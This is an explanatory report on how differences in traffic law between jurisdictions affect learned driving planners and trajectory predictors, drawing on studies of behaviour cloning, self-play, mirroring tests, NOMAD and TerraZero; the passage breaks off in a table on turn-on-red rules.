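# How Local Traffic Rules Affect Learned Driving Models

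## What changes for a driving model when the traffic rules change?

A learned driving model is software that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers or from practice in a simulator. Older systems followed instructions that engineers wrote by hand. Companies build learned models for robotaxis and driver-assistance systems, usually with data from a few cities. A road's jurisdiction is the country, state or city whose traffic law applies there, and two jurisdictions can require opposite things in what looks like the same situation. In San Francisco, a driver who has stopped at a red light may turn right unless a sign forbids it, while in New York City the turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) give these two cities as an example of a subtle difference, and the American and British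 driving sides as an example of an obvious one.

Five examples show how traffic rules vary. Traffic keeps to the right in the United States and most of Europe (right-hand traffic) and to the left in the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore (left-hand traffic). Some jurisdictions allow turn on red, which lets drivers turn at a red light into the nearest side road, on the right in right-hand traffic and on the left in left-hand traffic. Under priority to the right, common in continental Europe, drivers must give way to vehicles coming from the right unless a sign or signal indicates otherwise. At most roundabouts, entering drivers give way to circulating cars, but where plain priority to the right applies, circulating cars must give way to entering ones. Many cities give trams and buses special rights, such as a lane closed to cars at certain hours or priority for a bus pulling out from its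 stop.

### What the models take in and how they learn

The planner in a driving system chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and the predictor forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Steiner, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*, name two differences between the tasks. The planner receives its destination as an input, but the predictor does not have the other car's destination. The planner must also settle on a single path that the car can physically follow, while the predictor can offer several futures with a probability for each. The predictor that Steiner and colleagues start from outputs six joint futures for up to eight road users at a time. Some systems combine the two tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component that uses camera, lidar and radar inputs to forecast other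 road users' behaviour and generate the car's own trajectories.

Planners mainly work from either camera images or maps. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a camera-based planner that takes a picture of the road, the car's speed, a navigation command and a label for the region, and outputs five points for the car to pass through over the next 2.5 seconds. Map-based planners use no images. They take the positions and speeds of tracked vehicles and a lane-level map, which records each lane, its permitted direction and its connections. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner of this kind, whose only inputs are its own speed and goal, the vehicles nearby, and the surrounding road edges and lanes.

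A driving model's input affects how well it can follow local rules. A camera image shows any road sign or foreign number plate in view, but a map-based planner gets this information only if somebody has put it into the data. Map-makers also simplify what they record. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained their planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line, so a planner that reads only this map cannot tell them apart.

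Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the action a that the human driver took in each recorded scene x. Training minimises the sum of −log p(a|x) over all recorded moments. This sum has no term for traffic rules, so if the trained model stops at red lights, it does so because the recorded drivers stopped.

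Self-play trains a model without recorded driving. Copies of the model drive the other vehicles in a simulator, and the model improves by trial and error against a reward. Wang and colleagues give 1 for reaching the goal, subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road, and reward nothing else. Many ways of driving score well under a reward like this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a model with no goal beyond arriving safely may learn to drive backwards, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Because every other car is a copy of the model, a bad habit they all share doesn't lower the reward.

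Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in their Tartu simulator in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. No collisions happened, but the car on the main road, which had the right of way, yielded in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the model, the yielding changed in one of the 63 encounters. The reward had no term for yielding at the line, and the copies of the model had found a workable way of deciding who goes first that differed from the Estonian rule.

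Researchers often combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues begin with a cloned planner, then run self-play with a penalty for departing from it. Cornelisse and colleagues train by self-play from scratch, but keep the model close to a second one cloned from a small sample of human driving. Using thirty minutes of recordings cut the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. The recordings come from American roads, so the model presumably learns American habits from them.

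Researchers score the finished models in two ways. Open-loop testing compares the path a model proposes with the path a human driver took in the recording, and the proposed path is never driven. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in simulation, so each decision affects what it encounters next. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction. Open-loop testing is convenient, but *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a path that looks reasonable beside the recording may turn out differently once the planner has to replan repeatedly in a scene that reacts to it. Neither method checks whether the model obeys traffic law unless someone adds that to the score. The closed-loop criteria that Steiner and colleagues list for nuPlan, a planning benchmark with data from the United States and Singapore, cover driving direction and speed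 limits but not red lights or giving way.

### Two kinds of shift

When a driving model moves to a new place, it may encounter different scenes, such as narrower lanes, five-armed junctions or snow, even though the right action in any given scene stays the same. The right action may also change in scenes that look just as they did at home. Statisticians write the first as a change in p(x) and the second as a change in p(a|x), where x is the scene and a is the action, and the two problems need different solutions.

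*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts, one from a change in the mix of inputs, p(x), and one from a change in how outputs depend on inputs, p(y|x). In its running example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It is right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland. Part of the drop may arise because Maryland has more people of kinds that the model already got wrong or that were missing from its training data. Another part may arise because people with the same description are more or less likely to be employed in Maryland. This second part can be measured only on descriptions that occur in both states. Likewise, for driving, one can ask whether the law has changed the right action only for scenes that occur in both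 the training city and the new one, such as an ordinary red light at a four-way junction.

If only the scenes have changed, it is enough to add examples of the new scenes or give more weight to the old examples that resemble them. If the relation between scene and action has changed, training on old examples can do harm because the model learns the wrong actions from them. Cai and colleagues suggest either collecting labelled data in the new place or adding an input variable that makes the relation the same in both places. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) calls this case concept shift and states that adaptation is impossible without labelled data from the new place. This is true of a model that has only unlabelled scenes, but traffic is a slightly easier case than most because the new relation is also written in law.

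Moving a planner from Boston to Singapore changes both the road shape and the law, so a planner that does worse after the move may be failing on either. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, isolated the effect of the law with a counterfactual check. They wrote multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six countries, for models that take images and text and answer in text. For each question, they kept the scene fixed and substituted other countries' rules to check that the answer depended on local rules. This check, together with some basic quality filtering, cut roughly 17,000 candidate questions to about 5,800. The candidates came from scenes the researchers had already picked for their legal differences, so scenes in which the law alone decides the right action may be a fairly small part of driving.

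### The jurisdiction as a hidden variable

Call the jurisdiction z. Suppose a model learns by imitation from recordings made in several jurisdictions, with no label to separate them. What it learns is

p(a|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(a|x,z)

where the sum runs over the jurisdictions. The term p(a|x,z) is how often drivers in jurisdiction z take action a in scene x. The term p(z|x) is the share of scenes looking like x that came from z. The model therefore learns an average of local habits, weighted by how many such scenes each place supplied.

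A worked example, with invented numbers, shows what this does at a red light. Of the training scenes that look like the one in front of the car, 80% come from a place that permits the turn, and drivers there go 90% of the time. The other 20% come from a place that forbids it, where 2% of drivers go anyway. The model then gives "go" a probability of

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.724

and it gives this same figure in both places, because the scene is the same. In the permitting place that is somewhat timid. In the forbidding place it is 36 times the local rate.

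The car's action depends on how the planner uses the probabilities. A planner that samples from them goes 72.4% of the time, while one that picks the most likely action always goes, even where going is illegal. Some planners output positions instead of choosing between going and waiting, so their behavior depends on the training penalty. Zhu and colleagues describe the standard penalty as the absolute distance between the predicted and recorded points. The median of the recorded positions minimizes this penalty, and since most drivers went, the car goes too. If the penalty were the squared distance, the mean would minimize it, and the car would creep about 72% of the way into the turn, which no driver in either place did.

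More data with the same mixture cannot remove this error. The typical sampling error in the learned probability is about 0.014 with 1,000 such scenes and about 0.0004 with a million, but the probability still converges to 0.724. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general problem that when the same input occurs with different labels, even infinite data will contain mixed labels for it. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that measuring more features of each sample can reduce this kind of uncertainty, while collecting more samples does not.

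Changing the mixture only moves the error elsewhere. If each place supplies half of the scenes, the probability of going falls to 0.46, and a planner that picks the most likely action waits in both places. At a red light that is the better mistake, since waiting is legal and leads to little more than honking. Other rules have no similarly safe default. Neither side of the road is the more cautious choice, and a car that stops to give way when the drivers behind expect it to go can cause a crash.

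A visible cue does change the result. Suppose the scene contains something, perhaps the style of the traffic light, that raises the probability of the forbidding place from 20% to 95%. Then the probability of going is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

and the planner waits. By Bayes' rule, a cue has to be 76 times as common in the forbidding place as in the permitting one to shift the odds that far. Much weaker evidence is enough to reverse the decision of a planner that picks the likeliest action. It switches from going to waiting once the probability of the forbidding place passes about 45%, and a cue only 3.3 times as common there will do it. This cuts both ways. A kind of street tree could carry that much evidence in a small set of recordings, and the decision would then hang on the trees.

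So the error goes away only if the model gets information about z, either from a cue in the scene or from outside it. Zhu and colleagues supply it from outside, through the region label in their planner's input, and they call training across places without such a label "an ill-posed problem with ambiguous samples". *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well language models that accept images reason about traffic rules, names the jurisdiction in every question. Steiner and colleagues showed the same principle with a different hidden variable, the destination. When they added the car's route and goal to the predictor's input, its position errors for that car fell by around 10%, and the share of forecasts that missed the true path fell by 14.4%.

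If a model's training data come from just one jurisdiction, z never varies in them, and the model learns only the local habit. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a theorem that fits this case well, although it is not about driving. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, and a hidden coin toss determines the labels in a second region only. The uncertainty about a label in the second region stays at one bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation from that region removes it. If the second region is New York City and the coin toss is its rule on red lights, no number of hours of driving in San Francisco will reveal the rule in New York. Real observations are noisier than in Young's simplest case because some drivers break the law. For a noisy version, Young shows that the uncertainty still shrinks geometrically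 with each observation from the second region, so a few observations would remove much of it.

### Where the information lies

The five rules differ in how a model could find out which version applies.

| Rule | Lane directions on the map | Posted sign | Nowhere in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side of the road | Settle it | Seldom needed | |
| Turn on red | No help | Marks exceptions to the local default | The default itself |
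| Priority to the right | No help | Overrides the rule | The rule itself |
| Giving way at roundabouts | Show only which way traffic circulates | Settles it where a give-way sign stands at the entry | Who goes first if there is no sign |
| Trams and buses | Show reserved lanes, if the map records them | Gives lane restrictions and hours | Duties towards a bus leaving its stop or a tram letting passengers off |

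Which side of the road to drive on is the easiest rule to handle, because a lane-level map gives the permitted direction of every lane. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the map determines much of the difference in good driving between cities. This is surely right for this rule but much less convincing for those at the bottom of the table, and they acknowledge that map structure alone hardly captures factors such as local driving culture and social conventions.

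Even for something as basic as which side of the road to drive on, including the information in the map is not enough. The planner that Wang and colleagues cloned from Singapore driving kept to the left when they tested it on Boston streets, probably because every road in its training data had left-hand traffic. "Keep left" and "follow the lane's direction" always produced the same behaviour there, so training could not favour the second, which would also have worked in Boston. A model can use a cue about a traffic rule only if the rule varied in its training data, or if something else forced it to attend to the cue.

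The absence of a sign also has a meaning, which depends on z. At a red light with no sign, a driver may turn right in San Francisco but not in New York City. Priority to the right is the extreme case because the rule applies where there are no signs or signals to see. Even perfect vision would not help a model at such a junction unless it could infer the country from something else.

Ma and colleagues test that "something else" in one of their four groups of questions. The model has to infer the country from incidental clues such as number plates, sign designs, road markings and the look of the vehicles, and then answer a question about a traffic rule, even though the picture may not show the answer. The clues sharpen p(z|x), but the model must have learned p(a|x,z) beforehand. These clues distinguish countries better than cities. For example, New York State allows the turn on red outside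 New York City, but cars inside and outside the city carry the same plates.

### Why forecasts of other drivers fail too

The same formula applies to a predictor if a stands for what another driver does. The predictor's forecasts reflect the rules of the place where it was trained. With the invented rates from before, a predictor trained only where turning on red is forbidden gives a car waiting at the light a 2% chance of pulling out. Where the turn is permitted, nine in ten of those cars pull out, possibly into a gap that the planner meant to use. Moving a predictor in the opposite direction is less dangerous, but the planner keeps braking for cars that stay where they are. Priority to the right causes the same problem at unmarked junctions. A predictor trained where the bigger road goes first will forecast that a car in a side street on the right will wait, but in Tartu that car may be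 entitled to go. Correcting the planner's own driving does not fix this, because the planner would obey the local law but still rely on forecasts based on a foreign one.

The direct evidence on predictors concerns the driving side. *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) describes a predictor trained on a mix of left-hand and right-hand traffic. Some of its forecasts put the car on the wrong side of the road, and the researchers strongly believe that the model could not distinguish the two kinds of place. They based this on example pictures and did not measure the effect. *UniTraj* (2024) found a clear gap when predictors trained in one city forecast traffic in another, and attributed a poor result involving Singapore to its left-hand traffic. That is plausible, but the cities also differ in road layout, so the comparison does not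 show how much of the gap comes from the law.

At a red light, a predictor can use the recent movements of other cars to help infer the local rule. If two cars ahead have already turned on red, the place is more likely to be one that permits it, and a model trained on both kinds of place can adjust its forecast for the third car. But this evidence tends to come late, after the model has already made a wrong forecast for the first car that turned.

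Planners and predictors also need different things from local data. A predictor should forecast what people really do, including the 2% who turn illegally, while a planner has to keep to the law whatever other drivers do. Zhu and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local habit in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. A predictor without Pittsburgh data will not forecast this turn, so the car will start off at the green light and then have to brake hard. A planner that learned by copying Pittsburgh drivers may well make the turn itself.

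## Does a model trained in right-hand traffic drive on the wrong side in a left-hand country?

A planner that copies local drivers also copies the side of the road they use. In simulation, a planner cloned from Boston driving drifts to the right on Singapore's streets and sometimes hits an oncoming car head-on. Another planner, trained by self-play on maps of American cities, apparently keeps to the left in Singapore, although its training included no roads with left-hand traffic. The two results are compatible because the planners learned from different signals. The difference in driving side explains only part, perhaps a small part, of what goes wrong when a planner is moved to a new city.

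### A Boston planner on Singapore's streets

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this question. For each city, they drew 4,000 recorded nine-second scenes at random from nuPlan and used 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, one-north. They trained a planner for each city by behaviour cloning. Ten times a second, the planner chooses how far to move forward, how far to move sideways and how much to turn, with 256 options for each.

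The tests were closed-loop, and copies of the same planner drove all the moving vehicles in a scene. A run counts as a success if the car comes within two metres of its goal within nine seconds. Collisions and driving off the road do not end a run, so a run can count as a success even if the car crashes.

The Boston planner reached its goal in 55.77% of runs in Boston and 42.25% in Singapore. The Singapore planner reached its goal in 55.49% of runs in Singapore and 36.67% in Boston. Both planners are mediocre even in their own cities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small number of recordings. In the Singapore runs, a car that holds its speed and direction succeeds 19.45% of the time, and the human drivers' own paths, rounded to the planner's 256 options, succeed 88.26% of the time.

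In some of the failures, cars clearly drive on the wrong side. In one Singapore scene, two approaching cars under the Boston planner both drift to their right, towards the opposing lane, and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. In a Boston scene, the Singapore planner makes the opposite mistake. One car drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and a third drifts left until it leaves the road. By the end of that scene, three of the four cars have collided and none has reached its goal.

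The Singapore crash happens while the cars are changing sides. Once both copies of the Boston planner have crossed over, they can pass each other safely because both drive on the right. A human driver in Singapore would stay on the left and meet the planner's car in the same lane. A test in which copies drive all the cars therefore probably understates the danger.

Collisions make up a small part of the failures. The Boston planner failed in 57.7% of its Singapore runs. It failed after leaving the road in 36.0% of all runs, after a collision in 3.9% (these two groups overlap), and by running out of time without doing either in 20.5%. The low collision rate is weak evidence of how often the cars were on the wrong side. A typical test scene in Singapore has three vehicles, and about half of them are standing still, so a car can spend nine seconds in the oncoming lane without meeting another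 vehicle.

The cars also left the road for different reasons. The third car in the Boston scene did so because it tended to keep left. In a Singapore scene with narrow lanes, two cars driven by the Boston planner left the road within 2.4 seconds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lane width. Their failure counts do not separate the two causes.

### What the mirror test measures

Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenes to see how much the driving side matters. A mirrored scene has right-hand traffic but keeps the same lane widths, junction shapes and number of cars. The researchers then ran the unchanged Boston planner on these scenes. If the driving side caused the whole drop in success, the planner should have done about as well in mirrored Singapore as in Boston. They also ran the Singapore planner on mirrored Boston scenes.

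The table gives the success rates and a realism score, which measures how closely simulated driving matches recorded human driving. The score comes from a Waymo challenge for simulated traffic. It compares nine quantities, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, and gives double weight to collisions and leaving the road.

| Planner cloned from | Tested in | Success | Realism score |
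| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | Boston | 55.77% | 0.7022 |
| Boston | Singapore | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Boston | Mirrored Singapore | 43.96% | 0.6756 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.49% | 0.7011 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.67% | 0.6585 |
| Singapore | Mirrored Boston | 38.20% | 0.6278 |

Mirroring recovered 1.71 of the 13.52 percentage points that the Boston planner lost in Singapore, or about an eighth. In the other direction, it recovered 1.53 of 18.82 points, or about a twelfth. Wang and colleagues conclude that the driving side cannot be the only cause of the drop, and that road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density matter too. Their conclusion is convincing, but the result does not show that the driving side accounts for an eighth of the drop.

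One reason is noise, since the mirror results come without error ranges. If each of the 800 test scenes counted once, chance would move a success rate near 42% by about 1.7 points, which is as large as the gain. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the same scenes appear in both versions and many contain several cars, but the true gain could still be well above or below 1.7 points.

The causes of failure also overlap, so the share attributed to the driving side depends on which fault is fixed first. Suppose the habit of keeping right would spoil 20 of 100 runs, but 15 of those 20 would fail anyway because the lanes are too narrow for the planner. Mirroring then saves only five runs. It would save all 20 if the planner had already learned to handle narrow lanes.

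The success rate also measures wrong-side driving poorly. A car that crosses into the oncoming lane still counts as a success if it returns in time for its goal, even if it hits somebody on the way. A better measure would be the time each car spends in a lane meant for the opposite direction, but Wang and colleagues do not use it.

The realism scores add further doubt because they fell after mirroring, slightly for the Boston planner and by 0.03 for the Singapore planner. If mirroring only removed one fault, the driving should not look less human. The flipped scenes may differ from real ones in some way that affects the planner. Besides reflecting the map, the researchers had to reverse the stored direction of the road edges while keeping that of the lanes.

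Camera-based planners provide some separate evidence that performance in a new country depends on more than the driving side. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a planner trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a dataset with camera recordings from Boston and Singapore. Its planned paths averaged 0.61 metres from the recorded ones in Boston, and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths with a collision rose from 0.01% in Boston to 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in one-north and 0.51% in Holland Village. All three districts have the same traffic law and driving side, so something else must explain why the rate in Holland Village is about five times that in Queenstown. Different streets and traffic are likely causes, and chance may be another because collisions were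 so rare.

### Mirroring as a remedy

Mirroring is attractive as a remedy because it is nearly free. For a map-based planner, a program can flip the scene, let the planner choose an action, and flip the action back. If π(a|x) is the probability that the original planner takes action a in scene x, and M stands for the flip, the new planner is

π′(a|x) = π(Ma|Mx)

The mirror test is in effect a trial of this remedy, and the remedy gained less than two points.

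With cameras, one can flip the training images instead. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, using PilotNet, a small network that predicts a steering angle from a single image. They trained one copy on American recordings and another on a flipped version of the same recordings, and tested both on Australian highways. They then trained each copy further on about five hours of Australian highway driving. The errors below are average squared differences between the predicted and actual steering angles, with the equivalent in degrees.

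| Training | Squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American images | 344 | 18.5° |
| Flipped American images | 930 | 30.5° |
| American images, then Australian | 4.17 | 2.0° |
| Flipped American images, then Australian | 3.51 | 1.9° |

Flipping alone made the model much worse, perhaps because the steering angles were not reversed along with the images. Mehraban and colleagues describe flipping the images but don't mention reversing the angles. If the angles stayed the same, a left-hand bend would have looked like a right-hand bend but was still labelled with left steering, and the model would have learned to steer the wrong way in bends. The results fit this explanation. The predictions tended to go in the opposite direction to the true steering, with a correlation of −0.47, and a second, deeper network trained in the same way gave −0.55. Mehraban and colleagues instead blame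 mirrored road signs and other features that lose their meaning when reversed, which seems a weak explanation for an error of 30 degrees on a highway.

Flipping helped a little as preparation for training on the Australian recordings. It lowered the final squared error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for the deeper network. For PilotNet, that is an improvement of less than a fifth of a degree. Nearly all the improvement came from the Australian recordings, probably in part because they corrected for the change of camera and car. Local recordings are the usual remedy. They can be used to train a planner with a region label, as Zhu and colleagues did, or to train an existing planner further, as the British company Wayve did when it moved its planner from the UK to the US.

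Even a perfectly mirrored model would break some rules, because traffic law in left-hand countries is not a mirror image of the law in right-hand ones. At an unmarked crossroads, drivers give way to the right in both Germany, where they drive on the right, and Australia, where they drive on the left. A planner trained in Germany and then mirrored would wrongly give way to the left in Australia.

### Relearning the side of the road from a map

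Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy, NOMAD, retrains the planner in a simulated version of the new city. It needs a lane-level map, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers for the planner to copy.

The process starts with the planner cloned from the old city. A program then fills the new city's map with traffic. It picks lanes at random, favouring long ones, and places cars near the middle of the lane, facing the permitted direction. It leaves at least five metres between cars, and more at higher speeds. It sets each car's goal roughly nine seconds' drive ahead along the lanes, which is about 90 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Eight such scenes on each of 3,200 pieces of map make 25,600 training scenes. They contain starting points and goals but no examples of how to drive between them.

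Copies of the planner then practise in these scenes by self-play, with the reward already described, which covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road. To keep the driving human-like, the training also penalises departures from the original planner. It maximises

J − 0.08 × D

where J is the self-play objective and D is the average over all time steps of

Σ π₀(a|o) log [π₀(a|o) / π(a|o)]

Here π₀ is the original planner, π is the new one, o is what the car observes, and the sum runs over all possible actions a. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two planners agree, and it grows when the new planner gives a low probability to an action the original would often have taken.

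An example with invented numbers shows how strong this tie is. Suppose that on some Singapore street the Boston planner drifts right with probability 70% and holds its lane with probability 30%. A new planner that drifts right only 10% of the time has a D of about 1.03 there, and the penalty is 0.08 × 1.03, or about 0.08. Cutting the drift to 1% raises the penalty to about 0.21. Because the penalty rises slowly as a habit becomes rarer, the planner can drop a habit that keeps making it miss goals, but a habit that doesn't affect its goals stays.

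The planner presumably learns to keep left from the starting points and goals, which all lie on lanes in the permitted direction. The reward has no term for the driving side, but a car that drives on the right in Singapore is a lane's width away from its goal and risks colliding with other cars. The goals probably have more effect than the collisions, since the cars in the generated scenes are far apart. The average distance to the nearest other vehicle is 124 metres in a typical generated scene, compared with 27 metres in the recorded ones.

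After this training, the Boston planner reached its goal in 87% to 94% of the Singapore test runs, depending on the saved version. The versions with the highest success drive slightly less like humans, but their realism scores stay between 0.757 and 0.770, well above the original planner's 0.680. Failures after leaving the road fell from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%, and failures after a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the scenes with the head-on crashes, all the cars now keep to the correct side and reach their goals. However, the driving became less smooth, and the part of the realism score that covers speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42.

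Wang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came merely from the copies learning to cooperate with each other. They repeated the training five times and mixed cars from different runs in the same scene, which changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. When all the other cars replayed their human recordings, the retrained planners succeeded somewhat less often but still beat the original by a wide margin. Success rates were similar on a second set of 800 test scenes.

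Two further comparisons show the effects of training on Singapore's map and of starting from the cloned planner. With the same reward but self-play only on Boston scenes, the planner improved somewhat in Singapore but remained far behind the one trained on Singapore's map. A planner trained from scratch by self-play on Singapore's map reached the goal in about 99% of runs, but its realism score levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70.

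The researchers also moved a Boston planner to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps to the right. NOMAD improved it by about as much as it had improved the planners that had to change sides, so NOMAD does more than correct the driving side. The result is weaker evidence about why planners fail in a new city, because NOMAD also repairs faults unrelated to the move. In Singapore, the retrained Boston planner scored 87% to 94%, against 55% for the planner cloned from Singapore's own drivers. Much of the gain therefore makes up for the weakness of cloning from 3,200 scenes, and a similar gain should appear in any city, including Pittsburgh and Boston.

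### A planner that never copied anybody

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that did not need retraining. The researchers, most of them at the driving-software company Applied Intuition, trained it entirely by self-play, using maps from recordings but no human driving. As in NOMAD, a program places cars on lanes facing the permitted direction and gives them goals further along. The reward is much more detailed than NOMAD's, with penalties for driving at an angle to the lane, straying from its centre, reversing, and running red lights or stop signs.

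To test how well such planners work in new places, Wu and colleagues trained five of them, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's American data, all four nuPlan cities, the American nuPlan cities, Las Vegas alone, and five invented towns from the simulator CARLA. They then tested each planner on Waymo's data and in each nuPlan city. Only the set with all four nuPlan cities contains left-hand traffic, because it includes Singapore.

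In Singapore, the planner trained on the American nuPlan cities had a realism score of 0.747, the one whose training maps included Singapore had 0.748, and the one trained on Waymo's American maps had 0.753. Where a planner had trained made similarly little difference on the other test sets. The planner trained on the five invented towns scored on average only 0.011 below the best.

Equal realism scores are weaker evidence of left-hand driving than they appear, because none of the nine quantities behind the score measures whether a car is in a lane meant for its direction. In Singapore, the cloned Boston planner that Wang and colleagues tested drifts to the wrong side but scored only 0.02 below the local planner, so the score could partly miss this kind of error.

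Wu and colleagues also report a safety score, which is better suited to the question. In this test the planner controls only one car, while all the others replay their recorded movements. The score is the lowest of four marks, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the permitted direction and keeping enough time to react. A planner that drove against the traffic would score badly even if it did well on the other three. In Singapore the five planners averaged 0.833. Even if the one trained on Singapore's roads scored a perfect 1, the other four must have averaged at least 0.79, which would be impossible if they regularly drove on the right.

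The test is fairly small and easy. It uses about 100 scenes for each combination of planner and place, and the cars start where the recorded cars were, already on the left. The result is good evidence that the planners stay on the correct side for a few seconds, but the test does not show whether they can find that side after, say, leaving a car park.

### Why one planner kept its habit and the other did not

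The difference between the two planners probably does not come from access to lane direction. The TerraZero planner's input includes the direction, relative to the car, of up to 200 nearby pieces of road. The planner that Wang and colleagues cloned takes 13 numbers for each of up to 200 road elements. The researchers do not list these numbers, but lane direction is very likely among them, because they define a piece of map as its road layout together with its traffic direction, and they preserved the orientation of the lanes when they mirrored a scene.

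Whether a planner uses lane direction depends on how it was trained. Boston's drivers are almost never in the oncoming lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there, and a planner trained to imitate these drivers can predict their movements well from the road edges alone. It can therefore ignore lane direction without being penalized in training.

At every step, TerraZero's planner loses reward in proportion to the angle between its heading and the direction of its lane. The weight of this penalty varies from car to car, between 0.00025 and 0.025 per radian. Driving straight against the traffic is an error of π radians, so at ten steps per second, a car with the heaviest weight loses about 0.79 per second. A little over a second of this cancels the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. At the lightest weight, the loss is below 0.01 per second. A planner in self-play also makes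 mistakes, especially early on, so its training includes what happens in lanes where human drivers seldom go.

Wu and colleagues call the left-hand driving emergent and say it came about without explicit supervision. This is true in the sense that the planner was never trained on left-hand roads. But throughout training, its reward depended on following the lane's direction, and that rule is the same in Singapore as in Las Vegas.

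This explanation is incomplete, because a planner that keeps right on an American two-way road earns the same reward. Following the lane's direction may be easier to learn, since it takes one number from the input, while keeping right requires the planner to find the edges of the whole road. One-way streets may also help, since a habit of keeping right doesn't benefit a car in the left lane there. Wu and colleagues credit the combination of randomly varying the car dynamics and giving the planner the reward weights as input. They did not train a planner without the lane penalty or without the lane directions, so the cause is not established.

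Self-play alone is not enough. The Boston planner that practised on Boston scenes also trained by self-play, and it stayed far behind in Singapore. This may be because its reward had no term for lane direction, or because the KL penalty kept it close to a planner that had learned to drive in Boston.

### Rules that the map does not contain

The driving side is an easy case for both methods because the map shows which side to use. How well they handle other local rules depends largely on what each planner's input and reward contain.

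| | Planner cloned by Wang and colleagues | The same planner after NOMAD | TerraZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of lane direction in training | Human drivers' positions | Starting points and goals on the map | Starting points, goals and a penalty at every step |
| Traffic lights | Not in the input | Not in the input or the reward | In the input and the reward |
| Who goes first without signs or signals | Whatever the recorded drivers did | No term in the reward | No term in the reward |

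NOMAD can move a planner to the other side of the road, but it cannot teach the planner to stop at a red light, because the planner doesn't see the light and the reward penalizes running it only if a collision follows. The KL penalty makes matters slightly worse for such rules, because it preserves any habit from the old city that the new map and the reward do not contradict, even if that habit is illegal in the new city. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require a separate check that the planner follows local traffic regulations.

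TerraZero's planner observes traffic lights and loses at least 3 points of reward when it crosses a stop line on red, compared with the 1 point it gains for reaching a goal. Wu and colleagues mention no exception for a car that stops and then turns, so the planner would presumably wait at every red light in every country. That is legal nearly everywhere, but it is not what local drivers do in a city that allows turns on red. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the planner follows the local law on who goes first at an unmarked junction.

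## How can a model know whether turning on red is allowed?

A good camera can detect a sign about turning on red, but a planner has to learn the jurisdiction's default rule from a source other than the junction. Public driving recordings are a poor source because the colour of the light is often missing or was inferred from how cars moved.

### The law in different places

Most of the United States allows right turns on red by default. The City of Cambridge (2014), in Massachusetts, has a typical rule. Drivers may turn right on red after stopping fully and giving way to all vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, unless a sign forbids it. The city also publishes a list of places where it forbids the turn at all times. It lists each approach to a junction separately, so a junction can allow the turn from one street and forbid it from another.

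New York State has the same default, except in New York City. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1111* allows drivers to turn right after stopping at a steady circular red, "except in a city having a population of one million or more", and New York City is the only city in the state that large. Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red* (2019) counted 336 places in the city where a sign permits the turn, including 198 on Staten Island and six in Manhattan.

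Ma and colleagues compiled a handbook of traffic rules for other countries, partly from Wikipedia. They describe turning right on red as generally prohibited in Japan, the UK and Singapore, and as possible in China depending on traffic. But Japan, the UK and Singapore drive on the left, so the relevant rule there is the one for turning left on red. Japan and the UK also prohibit that by default, while Singapore allows it where a sign says so.

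Germany forbids turning on red unless there is a green arrow sign beside the light, and even then drivers must stop first. A model could easily confuse this sign with a lit green arrow, which lets drivers go without stopping.

| Place | Default at a plain red light | What a driver can see | What a driver must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the US | May turn after a full stop | Signs that forbid the turn | That the turn is otherwise legal |
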